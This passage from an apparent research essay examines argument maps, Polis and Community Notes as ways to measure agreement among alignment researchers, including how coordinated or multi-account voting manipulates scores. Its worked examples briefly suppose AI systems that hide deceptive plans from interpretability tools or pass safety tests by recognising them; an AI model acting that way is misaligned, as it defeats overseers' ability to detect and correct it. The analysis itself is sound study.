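Somebody has to enforce these rules. *From Shouting Matches to Argument Maps* (Klein, Spada and Paulson, 2023) describes an experiment with Italian party members in which each new post stayed hidden until a moderator had checked that it made a single point and was in the right place. Moderators could move a post or change its label from "pro" to "con", and the post's author could accept or reject the change. If a post was unclear, moderators sent its author advice.

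This order suits voting because moderators settle the wording before anyone votes. However, other users could edit a post after a moderator approved it, according to *Combined Application of Deliberatorium and Doparie in Italy* (2015), a case report on Participedia, an online library of public participation projects. If an edit changes "could" to "will", the earlier votes stay attached to a claim those voters never saw. Organisers should freeze the wording when voting opens and treat any revised claim as a new one.

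### Votes on a five-claim map

Here is an invented map of a dispute about whether interpretability will protect people from deceptive AI. The last column gives the number of readers, out of 100, who accept each claim.

| Claim | Place in the map | Accept |
|---|---|---|
| A. Interpretability tools will catch most deceptive AIs | Answers the question | 40 |
| B. An AI's deceptive plans leave traces in its internal workings | Supports A | 85 |
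| C. Training an AI against the tools teaches it to hide from them | Opposes A | 80 |
| D. Developers will keep the tools out of training | Objects to C | 60 |
| E. Competition will push companies to train against the tools | Opposes D | 50 |

These totals show that most readers accept B and C, so they largely agree about how AI systems work. They are much more divided over D and E, which are about what companies will do. Researchers would therefore probably gain more from discussing D or E than from arguing about C.

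But votes on the boxes don't record how much readers think each claim matters to the argument. D is an objection to C, but both can be true. A reader can believe that training against the tools would teach an AI to hide (C) and that no developer will do it (D), and so accept C without counting it against A. The DeepMind team's single ratings had the same problem. One remedy is to collect votes on the four links as well, by asking how much each claim would matter if it were true, though each reader then has to cast nine votes instead of five.

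The totals also don't show which claims affect people's opinion of A. Suppose all 40 people who accept A are among the 60 who accept D. Nobody who rejects D accepts A, so D may well be a crux. Now suppose instead that 24 of the 60 people who accept D accept A, and so do 16 of the 40 who reject D. That is 40% of each group, so opinions about D seem to make no difference to opinions about A. The table would show the same totals in both cases. The majority positions on linked claims can also contradict one another.

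Organisers who keep each person's votes together can tell these cases apart. Even then, a perfect match between votes on A and D wouldn't prove that D is a crux, because people who already trust interpretability may be more inclined to trust developers. To check, organisers could ask people who accept both claims whether they would still accept A if they learned that D was false. This question is a simpler form of the conditional forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's study.

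### Electoral reform on a forum and on a map

An argument map could improve people's reasoning, help them work together, or show more accurately who agrees with what. Studies of mapping often count all three as better deliberation, even though one can improve while another gets worse. For example, a group that works together smoothly may persuade its doubters to keep quiet, which makes the record of opinion less accurate.

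The most detailed comparison of an argument map with a forum took place in Italy in spring 2012. *Enabling Deliberations in a Political Party Using Large-Scale Argumentation* (Klein, Spada and Calabretta, 2012), a preliminary report, described it as one of very few evaluations of mapping on a large scale. The participants belonged to Insieme per il PD, an online community within Italy's centre-left Democratic Party. They discussed which electoral law Italy should adopt, which other questions about the system were important, and what the party should debate next.

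The researchers recruited 640 volunteers and divided them at random into four groups of 160, balancing the groups by characteristics such as age, education and influence in the party. Two groups used the Deliberatorium and two used a forum, a version of the same website without the map. The groups held discussions for three weeks, followed by a week of voting. The community's four top leaders took part under false names so that their status wouldn't sway anyone.

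The researchers recorded everything people did on the two sites. They also gave participants a questionnaire with 19 questions about how well they had understood one another, how well they had worked together and how easy the site was to use. To compare the content, moderators turned the forum discussions into maps after they had ended. These were some of the results:

| | Forum | Map |
|---|---|---|
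| People who completed the discussion | 152 | 152 |
| Average logins per user | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| Ideas | 290 | 78 |
| Moderators' hours during the discussion | 3 | 42 |
| Extra hours to turn the discussion into a map | 160 | 0 |

*Supporting Argumentation in Online Political Debate* (Iandoli, Quinto and colleagues, 2018) compared an argument map with a forum. The forum produced more activity and more ideas, and its users rated the collaboration more highly. Map users viewed and rated others' posts more, and posted fewer arguments defending their own ideas. They liked the experience less but were no more likely to drop out.

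The ratings of the collaboration come from only 95 of the 640 volunteers, and people who were frustrated may have been less likely to fill in the questionnaire. If so, and if the map frustrated more people than the forum did, the true gap in satisfaction is larger than reported. All the participants also supported the same party and knew they were in a research project, which probably made them more patient than most visitors to a website.

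The map groups posted more than twice as many arguments per idea as the forum groups, which Klein, Spada and Paulson treat as a sign of deeper discussion. But the forum had 3.7 times as many ideas, so the map groups posted fewer arguments in total unless they posted at least 3.7 times as many per idea. The map seems to have concentrated debate on a few proposals, which is helpful if they are the right ones. Some of the forum's 290 ideas may also have been near-duplicates that moderators would have kept out of the map.

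Klein, Spada and Paulson recommend forums for collecting ideas and argument maps for weighing options that people already know. That advice would suit alignment researchers, who have thousands of posts full of ideas but very few careful comparisons of them.

The drop in self-defence is harder to interpret. In a forum thread, it's natural to propose something and then explain it in the next comment. The map's users had to file each reason as a separate post, so some may have left out reasons they would have given on the forum. When moderators converted the forum discussions, they also had to decide which comments counted as arguments for which ideas. They knew which discussions came from the forum, so their expectations could have affected the count.

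The most relevant result for voting on claims is that people rated more posts on the map. Participedia suggests that a post with a single point is easier to rate and that the rating means more. This is plausible, given the trouble with agreement votes on comments that make several claims. But people also had to look through the map to find a place for their own posts, and the experiment can't show whether they rated more posts because single points are easier to rate or because they saw more posts.

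More ratings don't necessarily give a better picture of agreement. Participants gave each post between one and five stars, and four stars could mean that a proposal was right, well argued or just interesting. Klein, Spada and Paulson asked participants about their preferences among electoral laws before the discussion and held a vote at the end. They could have tested whether ratings on the map matched those preferences and votes better than ratings on the forum did, but they report no such test.

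### Why people prefer a conversation

A later experiment suggests that maps are less pleasant to use because they leave out the social side of discussion. *On online collaboration and construction of shared knowledge* (2016) compared an ordinary forum, a mapping tool, and a mapping tool with added social information, as participants discussed and predicted the price of a commodity. Collaboration got gradually worse as the researchers removed conversation and then other social cues. This finding is based on users' experience of working together, so it doesn't show whose predictions were more accurate.

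In conversation, people keep checking that they have understood each other. One person asks "Do you mean current systems or future ones?" and the other answers in a sentence. An argument map has no obvious place for that exchange, since neither the question nor the answer is an argument. Many of the misunderstandings in CaML's polls were of this kind, so leaving out conversation would probably make the votes less accurate and the map less enjoyable.

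The 2016 study recommends adding social feedback and ways for people to clarify what they mean. A map used for voting could show who is working on a claim and let people ask what it means, while hiding the votes to prevent herding. The Deliberatorium in the Italian experiment let people leave casual comments that did not appear on the map, but its users still rated their collaboration lower than the forum's users rated theirs.

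Maps may make discussion more polite. Klein and Majdoubi (2024) report in *The medium is the message* that a structured discussion halved the number of highly toxic posts, meaning rude or unreasonable ones likely to drive people away. More than 800 people, nearly all from the UK, discussed eight newspaper articles on subjects such as vaccination and extremism. About half used a forum and the rest used the Deliberatorium. Neither site had moderators.

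The forum groups wrote 915 posts and the map groups wrote 812. A program that scores toxicity from 0 to 1 gave the forum posts an average of 0.19 and the map posts an average of 0.14. Klein thinks people exaggerate on forums to get attention, because new posts soon bury old ones. On a map, a point stays next to the claim it addresses, even if its author states it calmly.

Attention may well be part of the explanation. But people using a map also have to write questions, answers and arguments, which tend to be more formal than replies. The program could give formal sentences lower toxicity scores even if the people writing them were no more respectful. Klein acknowledges that the program is also easy to fool. A sarcastic remark about someone being a so-called expert scored only 0.04, while a sympathetic comment that quoted an insult scored 0.76. In the Italian experiment, map posts were about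 half as toxic as forum posts, but the moderators might have helped. The later experiment had no moderators, which rules out that explanation.

Alignment forums are already fairly polite, so argument maps would probably improve discussion there only slightly. They would help most in long, heated threads, where most readers stop voting after a few replies. A map would list the disputed point separately, near the claim it concerns, so that people who hadn't read the whole thread could find it and vote on it.

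### Reasoning with a diagram

Most people on a discussion site read without writing, so it matters whether they can follow a map. In *New Ways of Deliberating Online*, De Liddo and Buckingham Shum (2014) watched ten people from the Open University in Britain search a set of arguments for solutions to a problem, connections between the solutions, and contrasts in the wider debate. Five saw the arguments as an indented list and five as a network of coloured boxes and arrows. Each task took two or three minutes.

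People using the network completed the tasks more easily than people using the list, who gave most of the wrong answers. The network's users relied on the colours and labels of the links, such as the red ones marked "challenges". They also enjoyed the experience more, while some of the list's users felt lost or gave up.

With five people in each group, one or two unusually capable participants could have produced much of the difference. The tasks also favoured the network, since connections are easier to find when the screen shows them as lines. The list contained the same solutions and evidence as the network, already sorted into supporting and challenging points, so the study did not compare a map with an ordinary thread. Since the Deliberatorium shows its map as an indented list, the study is better evidence about how to display a map than about whether to build one.

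University courses give some evidence that practice with argument maps improves reasoning. A meta-analysis by Alvarez Ortiz found that a one-semester course using argument mapping raised students' critical thinking scores by at most about 0.6 standard deviations more than other courses did. A forum voter who looks at a map for ten minutes can't expect much of that benefit.

The strongest results come from BARD, a system in which small groups build Bayesian networks. These are diagrams whose arrows show which events make others more or less likely, with probabilities attached. Like an ordinary argument map, a Bayesian network shows that one claim supports another, but it also calculates by how much.

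Suppose an AI will pass a safety test if it has good values or recognises the test, and will fail otherwise. You think there is a 50% chance that it has good values and, independently, a 30% chance that it recognises the test. The chance that it passes is $1 - 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.65$. If it passes, the chance that it has good values rises to $0.5/0.65$, or about 77%. If you then learn that it recognised the test, the chance falls back to 50%, because it would have passed whatever its values. People often don't lower their estimate enough in such cases, and one of the problems in the BARD experiment had this structure.

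*Individuals vs. BARD* (2020) describes a randomised experiment that began with 256 people. The researchers put 198 into 25 teams of six to nine that used BARD. The other 58 worked alone with ordinary office software and some training in calculating probabilities with pen and paper. Participants worked on three problems with known answers over five weeks. Markers gave points for correct probabilities and for mentioning the facts that justified them.

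BARD teams scored 1.4 to 2.2 standard deviations higher than the individuals, depending on the problem. If the individuals' scores followed a bell curve, the average team would have beaten about 92% of individuals on the problem with the smallest difference and nearly 99% on the one with the largest. The report format did not seem to bias the markers. When researchers disguised some BARD reports as individuals' reports and some individuals' reports as BARD reports, the scores did not change noticeably.

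These effects are too large to dismiss, but they come from using teams as well as from using diagrams. Each team had about five active members on average. If five people write separate reports and can tell which is best, the one they submit will score about 1.16 standard deviations above the average for people working alone, even without any discussion or diagrams. Real teams don't always recognise their best report, so this is an upper estimate of the gain from selection. The estimate equals most of the smallest effect and about half of the largest.

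An earlier experiment by the same research team gives clearer evidence that the network itself helps. People working alone with BARD scored about 0.8 standard deviations higher than people using a word processor. The gap was 1.4 when the researchers counted only the answers, not the written justifications. In another experiment, people improved their diagrams after seeing ones they believed came from other members of their group. None of these experiments compared BARD teams with teams using ordinary software, which would be the most direct test of what the diagram adds to teamwork.

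The problems also supplied the probabilities, and BARD calculated what followed from them. Alignment researchers have no agreed probabilities to enter, and much of their disagreement is about what those probabilities should be. A network could still usefully show that a researcher's conclusion doesn't follow from their own estimates, but it couldn't show which of two researchers was right if each one's conclusion followed from their estimates.

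BARD's design could also be useful for mapping opinion, because people have to do their own work at each step before they can see anyone else's. The team then settles on a single report, so its members' disagreements may disappear from the final result, but an organiser could keep the private networks and compare them. The comparison could show whether two researchers drew the same arrows with different numbers or disagreed about whether an arrow belonged there. A vote on separate claims wouldn't show that difference. But the work is demanding, and about half the participants dropped out even though they were paid and had two hours of training.

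### Kialo and Arbital

Kialo, a public debating website, has a structure similar to the Deliberatorium's. Its users build a tree of arguments for and against a statement and rate how much impact each argument has on the claim above it. Such a rating is more like a vote on an arrow than a vote on a box. In the five-claim map, someone who accepts C but expects developers to keep the tools out of training would give C a low rating, and so would someone who thinks C is false. Kialo's ratings can help readers find arguments that others take seriously, but a survey of beliefs would also need a vote on whether each claim is true.

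Arbital was a more direct attempt to collect opinions on claims from people who write about alignment. Yudkowsky proposed the website in 2014, and Alexei Andreev started building it with him in January 2015. *Arbital postmortem* (Andreev, 2018) describes an ambitious plan to begin with explanations of difficult subjects and later add debates, ratings and a karma system. The team first meant to explain AI safety but soon focused on mathematics, hoping to reach a wider audience.

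Many people said they wanted intuitive explanations of mathematics, but few would write them. At its height, Arbital had about a dozen regular writers and between 50 and 200 readers a day. In the second half of 2016, Arbital's team turned to discussion. It built pages that each contained one claim, and users could vote on the claim by giving a probability or marking how far they agreed. Bloggers could link to a claim from their posts, and other writers could reuse it, so votes from many discussions would collect in one place.

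This is very close to what claim-level voting needs, but it lasted only a few months. Andreev burned out at the start of 2017 and, after a month's break, no longer believed the plan would work. He had concluded that nearly everyone wanted better online debate but "almost nobody was willing to put in any kind of work". His two remaining colleagues wanted to continue with the plan, and they left when the team couldn't agree. Andreev spent the rest of 2017 on a blogging site for mathematicians, burned out again and closed the company.

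Andreev also blames several decisions that had nothing to do with claims. For a long time Yudkowsky was the only serious user, so the team built complicated features for him. The two founders disagreed about whether to look for users early or finish the product first, and nobody on the team liked recruiting users. Yudkowsky had expected to find users once the product was ready, but Andreev says the product never got far enough to test this. Yudkowsky and Andreev's colleagues reviewed the account before he published it, though the opinions are Andreev's own.

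In the comments, one person who had been invited to write for Arbital explained why they never wrote much. On a mathematics question-and-answer site, they could help someone with a specific problem and be thanked within minutes, whereas an Arbital page would have no particular reader and bring little credit. They also disliked having to fit their explanations into a sequence that depended on other people's pages. People who write alignment posts might object to a shared map for the same reason, since their arguments would depend on claims that someone else had worded.

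Arbital is good evidence that a website can't rely on busy people to split their arguments into single claims for free. It is weak evidence about voting, because its claim pages never had enough time or users to show whether the vote totals reflected informed opinion. In CaML's polls, the organisers wrote the statements and readers readily voted on them. People seem much more willing to vote on claims than to write and link them, so a small group of organisers should probably do the writing.

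### Letting a language model draw the map

Converting the Italian forum discussions into maps took moderators 160 hours. Language models could now do most of this work in minutes by pulling the claims out of a post, removing duplicates and proposing links. Authors would not have to change how they write. Klein already thought that software that compares the meaning of sentences could catch most repeated points.

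When a model builds an argument map, its errors matter more than its speed. If it leaves out a claim, nobody can vote on it. If it merges "AI could hide from interpretability tools" with "AI will hide from interpretability tools", people who disagree will appear to be voting on the same claim. If it links a claim in the wrong direction, an objection becomes a supporting argument. A summary may also omit a condition stated in the surrounding paragraph, as some short summaries in the DeepMind survey seem to have done.

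Even a low error rate adds up over a long argument. If a model represents each claim correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it has a 36% chance of getting all 20 claims in a post right. At 99%, the chance is 82%. The post's author can catch many mistakes by checking the list of claims before voting opens, which takes far less effort than writing the list.

Organisers could measure a model's mapping errors on a few dozen forum posts. The model and two people would each map every post independently. People will also disagree about some claims and links, so organisers would check whether the model differs from each person more than the two people differ from each other. Each post's writer could then mark which extracted claims they hold and which important ones are missing. If the model does well on claims but badly on links, organisers could use it to write the ballot and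 have people draw the links.

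## Polis and Community Notes as tests of voting on statements

Polis and Community Notes, two systems outside the alignment field, have collected votes on single statements from far more people than any of the polls described so far. Polis is open-source software that governments and campaigns use to find where a public agrees. Community Notes lets users of X, formerly Twitter, write corrections to misleading posts and rate one another's corrections. Both systems use a cross-group agreement score, which is high only when people who usually disagree endorse the same statement. X shows a correction to the public only if it scores well, so people have a strong motive to manipulate the score, and researchers have studied how well it resists manipulation.

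### How a Polis conversation works

The organiser of a Polis conversation sets a topic and writes some opening statements. Each participant sees one statement at a time and chooses "agree", "disagree" or "pass". Participants cannot reply to a statement, but one who objects can submit a new statement of up to 140 characters. Other people vote on it, either immediately or after the organiser approves it. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) gives the example of a conversation about whether cats or dogs make better pets, in which somebody adds that rabbits are undervalued.

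Because Polis doesn't allow replies, people have to submit objections as new statements, which others can vote on. For example, a researcher might answer the claim that interpretability tools will catch deceptive AIs by submitting the statement that this will work only while the AIs are fairly weak. Polis doesn't record that the second statement answers the first, so the result is a list of claims that doesn't show how they relate.

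Polis then sorts the participants into groups. It builds a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement, and fills each gap with the average answer to that statement. It then places everyone on a two-dimensional map, where people with similar answers are close together. To do this it uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which people's answers vary most. A clustering algorithm divides the people on the map into two to five groups. Participants can see which statements set each group apart and which all the groups accept.

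### Scoring agreement across groups

The documentation page The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, from the non-profit behind Polis, gives the formula for the score. If $A_g$ members of group $g$ agree with a statement and $V_g$ members vote on it, the score is

$$\prod_g \frac{A_g+1}{V_g+2}$$

Each fraction estimates the chance that a random member of the group would agree. The added 1 and 2 make this estimate 50% when nobody in the group has voted, and keep it from reaching 0% or 100% after only a few votes.

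Suppose there are two groups, one of 80 people and one of 20, and everyone votes on two statements:

| Statement | Agree, group of 80 | Agree, group of 20 | Overall support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 70 | 2 | 72% | 0.12 |
| Y | 56 | 15 | 71% | 0.51 |

For X the score is $\frac{71}{82}\times\frac{3}{22}\approx0.12$, and for Y it is $\frac{57}{82}\times\frac{16}{22}\approx0.51$. X is slightly ahead in an ordinary count, but its score is far lower than Y's because the smaller group almost unanimously rejects it.

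The score depends heavily on how the software draws the groups, as the documentation warns. If it had split the same 100 people into two groups of 50, with 36 supporters of X in each, X would also have scored 0.51. A statement with 70% support in every group scores about 0.49 when there are two groups and 0.17 when there are five, so scores from different conversations aren't comparable.

Missing votes can also make the score misleading. If nobody in the smaller group had seen X, it would have scored 0.43, over three times its score after that group saw and rejected it. An organiser who ranks statements by this score should first check that every group has cast a reasonable number of votes on each one.

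### Groups that depend on the software

Gelauff collected records of almost 6.9 million votes from 119 Polis conversations, each with at least 100 participants. Participants had access to fewer than half of the statements people wrote. They answered more statements when the number remaining looked manageable, which is a good reason to keep a poll short.

The more serious finding is that the votes alone are not enough to reproduce the groups Polis reports. Polis updates its analysis as votes come in, and each update starts from the results of the last one, so the final groups depend partly on the conversation's history. Yet press coverage and research papers often lead with the number of groups as if it were a fact about the public. Gelauff recommends that organisers run their own analysis on all the data at once after voting closes.

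Polis's handling of missing votes is another weak point. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) objects that Polis attributes opinions to people who never expressed them, and notes that principal component analysis was not designed for yes-or-no data. The first objection is stronger when more votes are missing. *Understanding Americans' Views on AI*, by Kroner Dale, Narayanan and Megill, reports a survey of over 1,000 Americans run on a newer version of Polis. The survey had about 150 opening statements and 1,000 more from participants, who cast 77 votes each on average, so a typical person voted on about 7% of the statements. Any analysis of how participants' opinions relate to each other has to fill in or work around the other 93%.

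### What Polis has been good for

The best-known use of Polis is by vTaiwan, a public consultation project that combined it with other tools to gather views on how Taiwan should regulate Uber. The consultation influenced national policy, but the mix of tools makes it hard to say how much Polis contributed. In Austria, more than 5,000 people took part in five Polis conversations that ran alongside a national climate assembly in 2022. The largest conversation in Gelauff's collection belonged to Aufstehen, a left-wing German movement that asked its early supporters in 2018 what it should stand for. It drew 33,547 participants and over two million votes, 26% of them cast in the first 24 hours. People who voted that early and didn't come back had no chance to vote on statements written later.

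These cases show that large numbers of people will vote on short statements written by strangers, but not that the resulting groups and scores describe those people's opinions well. Gelauff cites one randomised trial that comes closer to testing this, in which Venkat showed a nationally representative sample summaries produced by Polis and by two other algorithms. Participants felt better represented by a method from social choice theory than by Polis. Feeling represented isn't the same as being described accurately, but if people don't recognise their views in a summary, that is a reason to doubt it.

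### Polis among people who discuss AI risk

Nobody seems to have published a Polis exercise limited to alignment researchers. The closest is a poll about artificial general intelligence that a LessWrong user opened to the site's readers in late 2022. According to *Poll Results on AGI*, 74 people cast 2,095 votes on 55 statements. That is an average of 38 votes per statement and about half of all possible votes, a much larger share than in most Polis conversations. Even if the voters had been a random sample of a larger group, the percentages for each statement would have had a margin of error of about 15 points.

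Polis sorted voters into two groups. The first mostly expected AGI soon and thought it very dangerous, while the second expected it later and thought it somewhat dangerous. In the first group, 90% agreed that a robustly general, human-level "AI scientist" would be able to improve itself to superhuman levels through research, compared with 33% in the second. This statement is a promising candidate for a crux, though the poll didn't measure whether anyone's view of the danger depended on it.

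The groups were unstable. A commenter on *LessWrong Poll on AGI*, the post that launched the poll, saw their number fall from five back to two as votes came in. For a while, there was a stable third group of people who expected AGI soon but didn't think it would be very dangerous. With that group gone, a reader of the final report would see only a single range of opinion from worried to relaxed, with no sign that people who agree about timing can disagree about danger.

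The statements with majority support were less interesting. For example, three-quarters of voters agreed that companies or universities would probably build AGI before any government did. Many of the statements that voters passed on referred to things few readers knew, such as one researcher's "training story" about an AI that maximises diamonds. Polis lists such statements as areas of uncertainty, but voters were often unsure what the statements meant.

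Users of the EA Forum had similar complaints about a Polis poll on how effective altruism should govern itself, held after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange with close ties to the movement. The poll had 220 respondents and 185 statements. A commenter on *Polis cluster poll* called many of the majority statements anodyne, such as the one that FTX's top team had made poor decisions. The organiser had warned people not to use the poll to say what percentage of the movement believed something, but the automatic report began with a list of statements on which at least about 60% had voted the same way. Another complaint was that the "pass" button didn't distinguish people who were unsure from people who skipped the statement.

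### How Community Notes removes viewpoint

On Community Notes, a contributor writes a short note explaining why a post is misleading, usually with a link to a source. Other contributors rate the note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The core of the scoring system is a model that predicts the rating that user $u$ will give note $n$:

$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n$$

The baseline $\mu$ reflects how positive ratings are in general, and $i_u$ reflects how generous this rater is. The last term, $f_u f_n$, is the match between the rater's viewpoint and the note's. It raises the predicted rating when the two are on the same side and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The note's helpfulness after accounting for the other terms is $i_n$. The system estimates all these numbers from the ratings, without labels for who is left-wing or right-wing. It chooses values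 that make the predictions close to the real ratings, with a penalty for large values.

In a simplified example, suppose the baseline is 0.3, all raters are equally generous, and each has a viewpoint of either +1 or −1. Ninety raters at +1 mark a note helpful and ten at −1 mark it not helpful. If we ignore the penalties, the only values that fit are $i_n=0.2$ and $f_n=0.5$, since $0.3+0.2+0.5=1$ and $0.3+0.2-0.5=0$. The note would get the same score with fifty raters on each side. If 75% of the raters on each side mark a second note helpful and the rest mark it not helpful, the average rating is 0.75 on both sides, so $f_n=0$ and $i_n=0.45$.

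To appear in public, a note generally needs $i_n$ of at least 0.40, $f_n$ between −0.5 and 0.5, and a pass on some further checks. The first note in the example fails although 90% of its raters liked it, while the second meets both thresholds with 75% of its raters liking it. Since late 2025, X has also used a second model that allows notes to appear with fewer ratings.

The penalty on large values of $i_n$ is five times the penalty on viewpoint. When support for a note could come from either quality or shared viewpoint, the model therefore tends to put it down to viewpoint. The penalty also makes the threshold partly a test of how many people have rated the note. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that it works like adding about nine imaginary ratings that show no support. If $\bar r$ is the average amount by which the real ratings exceed what the raters' generosity and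 viewpoints would predict, a note with $k$ ratings needs

$$\bar r \ge 0.40\left(1+\frac{8.97}{k}\right)$$

This comes to 0.76 with ten ratings, 0.47 with 50 and 0.44 with 100. Caution about small samples is sensible when a mistake would show a bad note to millions of people, but it means that "needs more ratings", the status of most notes, covers both notes that divide people and notes that few people have rated. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 waiting notes that failed only the helpfulness threshold, and found that 34% of them would pass if they got enough further ratings like the ones they already had. Many never will, because new ratings stop coming in within days. A poll of researchers that used the same rule would report a lack of agreement on some claims only because too few people had voted on them.

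### How many notes appear, and how good they are

X published 91,670 (10.7%) of the 857,256 notes that contributors wrote between November 2025 and August 2026. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) analysed an earlier dataset that runs to January 2025, in which 7.9% of notes were rated "helpful", 4.0% were rated "not helpful" and the other 88.1% needed more ratings. Meta, which uses a version of X's algorithm, publishes about 6% of notes.

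Community Notes are slow to appear. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports an average delay of 26 hours for notes up to January 2025. ISD, a think tank that studies online extremism and disinformation, found a median of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and a helpful note. New ratings can still take down a published note, and X fixes a note's status only two weeks after it is written, according to *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026).

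The notes that do appear are mostly good. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which 97% of notes on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate, and another in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. The total effect on misinformation is smaller than these figures suggest, because a note typically appears after about 80% of the engagement with a post.

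Delay hardly matters for a survey of researchers, who can wait a week for the result, but the system's omissions matter more. ISD found that accurate, well-sourced notes on politically charged events often went unpublished, and Truong and colleagues cite a study in which 74% of misleading posts with accurate notes never displayed one. So a high cross-group score is fairly good evidence that a note is sound, at least on subjects where people can check the sources, but a low score is very weak evidence that it's wrong.

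People who rate Community Notes on X usually choose which notes to rate, and they often choose ones on posts they have strong feelings about. X therefore sometimes shows notes to users at random and labels the resulting ratings. Laprevotte used these ratings as an independent check and found that 91% of the random raters' clear verdicts on published notes were "helpful". An alignment forum could easily do the same by inviting random members to vote on a claim and comparing their answers with those of people who voted without an invitation.

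### Coordinated votes and false agreement

The simplest attack is to ask your followers to vote. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes an account called Shadow of Ezra, which posted a false story about Jacqueline Kennedy on X. A note refuting the story reached "helpful" status in about three hours. The account then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as not helpful, and about a day later the note lost its status. Researchers found at least twenty more such requests from this Telegram channel and one other. The subscribers' votes very likely helped, though the timing doesn't prove they were decisive.

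Simulations suggest that a small minority of raters can block helpful notes. In one by Truong and colleagues, 5% to 20% of raters could suppress the helpful notes they targeted. In another, about 12% of raters consistently marked down notes that deserved publication, without coordinating, and the system published only unhelpful notes. X's algorithm removes raters who often disagree with the final verdicts, but it can no longer identify them once there are enough of them to change the verdicts. These percentages come from simulated raters and X's own thresholds, so they won't carry over exactly to a poll of researchers, but 12% of a 150-person poll is only 18 people.

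Selvam and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes at X, showed how to fake agreement between opposing camps, which ought to be harder than blocking a note because it requires support from both sides. The system infers a rater's viewpoint from past ratings, so someone with several accounts can give each a different apparent viewpoint and then use them all to endorse the same note. In their test, up to 10.7% of notes with at least ten ratings and a below-median helpfulness score could have been pushed over the threshold with fewer than ten extra ratings. The test covered only the core model, without X's other defences, such as a search for groups of accounts that rate together and a waiting period before a note appears. X has since added protections against this attack.

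The same study found that a "not helpful" rating sometimes raises a note's score. Each new rating changes the model's estimates of both the note's viewpoint and its helpfulness, and occasionally the change in viewpoint outweighs the change in helpfulness. An honest rater can't know when this will happen. Researchers would probably not accept a system in which voting against a claim can help it. Reporting simple percentages for each group avoids the problem.

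Making notes harder to suppress can also make them easier to promote. Laprevotte proposed a rule that publishes a note when the evidence from its raters is stronger than the evidence behind several notes X has already published. Adding this rule to X's system cut the share of targeted notes that one established account could suppress from 24.4% to 5.6%, but raised the share that five accounts could promote from 4.0% to 17.7%. Whoever designs the poll has to decide whether it is worse to miss a real agreement or report a false one. For a survey of opinion, a false one is probably worse, because a missed claim can go into the next round, while a false consensus may end up in a policy briefing.

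Polis has a different weakness. Its score multiplies the groups' support regardless of their size, so a small group can veto any statement. Ten duplicate accounts that vote alike and end up in a group of their own can hold a statement's score to $1/12$, however many other people accept it. Organisers can choose whether to require participants to log in. Gelauff excluded only two of the 271 conversations in the collection because of doubts about the votes, but careful cheating would be hard to spot in anonymous data.

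People can also manipulate a Polis conversation by writing statements. Someone who wants an opinion to look popular can submit it in a dozen wordings or attach it to a truism. Moderators can remove duplicates and split statements that make two claims, and in the American survey they removed 300 submissions. This works, but it moves the power to shape the result from participants to moderators. As the theory of linked judgments showed, no voting rule removes every reason to misreport a belief, so organisers have to know who is voting.

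### Notes that AI writes and people rate

Since September 2025, X has let AI programs propose notes, but human ratings still decide which ones appear. SpaceXAI, the company behind X, runs the largest of these programs, the Community Writer. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of published ones. The number of human and AI notes reaching "helpful" status each day rose by 86% in about a year.

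Community Notes is now short of people willing to rate notes. A note effectively needs ten ratings to be published, and 54% of waiting notes had fewer. X therefore limits how many notes AI programs can submit. A new program has to pass automatic checks on 50 trial notes for working links, abusive language and probable helpfulness. After that, its daily limit depends on its record. A program whose helpful notes outnumber its unhelpful ones by 10% of all its recent notes can submit 50 a day, and one that reaches 20% can submit 500. The Community Writer also deletes notes whose early ratings suggest they are unlikely to succeed, so it produced half of the published notes with only 22% of the ratings.

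Polls of alignment researchers would face the same shortage. A language model can extract hundreds of claims from a few long posts, but nobody will vote on that many. Organisers would need some kind of quota, though not X's version. Miller and colleagues trained their program to predict what raters would find helpful and to hold back the rest, which makes sense when the aim is to publish good corrections. But a program rewarded for writing alignment claims that both camps accept would soon produce claims that nobody doubted. Organisers would do better to let the program propose claims freely and then choose a short list that covers the main disputes.

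### A field of a few hundred or a few thousand people

In a small field, everyone can vote on every claim, which is a large advantage. When Truong and colleagues simulated 2,000 people who each rated all of 2,000 notes, X's algorithm wrongly held back only 1.3% of the helpful ones. When they simulated a more realistic pattern, with less than 1% of the possible ratings, it held back more than 40%. The two simulations also differed in other ways, so the missing ratings may not explain the whole difference. If 200 researchers each voted on the same 40 claims, which would take each of them about ten minutes at 15 seconds per claim, there would be no missing votes to estimate with a model.

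The number of voters needed depends on the size of the smallest camp. To estimate a camp's support for a claim to within 15 percentage points, an organiser needs about 43 votes from a random sample of its members. If the camp makes up a fifth of the field, the organiser needs about 215 voters overall, assuming everyone answers every question. If people answer half of the questions, the number rises to 430. If they answer 7%, as in the American survey, it passes 3,000, which may be more than the number of alignment researchers in the world. Letting participants add statements throughout the vote, as Polis does, therefore suits large publics better than small fields, which have one more reason to gather their claims before voting opens.

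Organisers can test whether their groups are stable by leaving out a random tenth of the voters, running the clustering again and repeating this many times. If people often switch groups, the groups aren't worth reporting. The LessWrong poll would probably have failed this test. Defining the groups beforehand is safer. Polis lets organisers include statements about the voters, such as "I currently own a cat", and an alignment poll could ask about employer, research area or estimate of the risk from AI. But the organisers then decide which divisions matter.

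Defining several sets of groups also helps address a limitation of X's model, which places everyone on a single scale. If that scale ran from optimists to pessimists about AI, a claim could score highly because both optimists and pessimists agreed with it, even if it divided people who trust AI companies from people who don't. With a few hundred complete ballots, organisers can check how much support each claim has in every group.

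Privacy is harder to protect in a small field, because colleagues may recognise one another's patterns of answers. X releases every rating after 48 hours, and Polis offers anonymous vote data for download. Nearly all the research described here relied on such data. Organisers of a vote among alignment researchers could instead give the full ballots only to an outside analyst, under a promise of confidentiality. Other researchers would then have to trust the analyst, because they couldn't run the clustering themselves.

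### Agreeable claims and true ones
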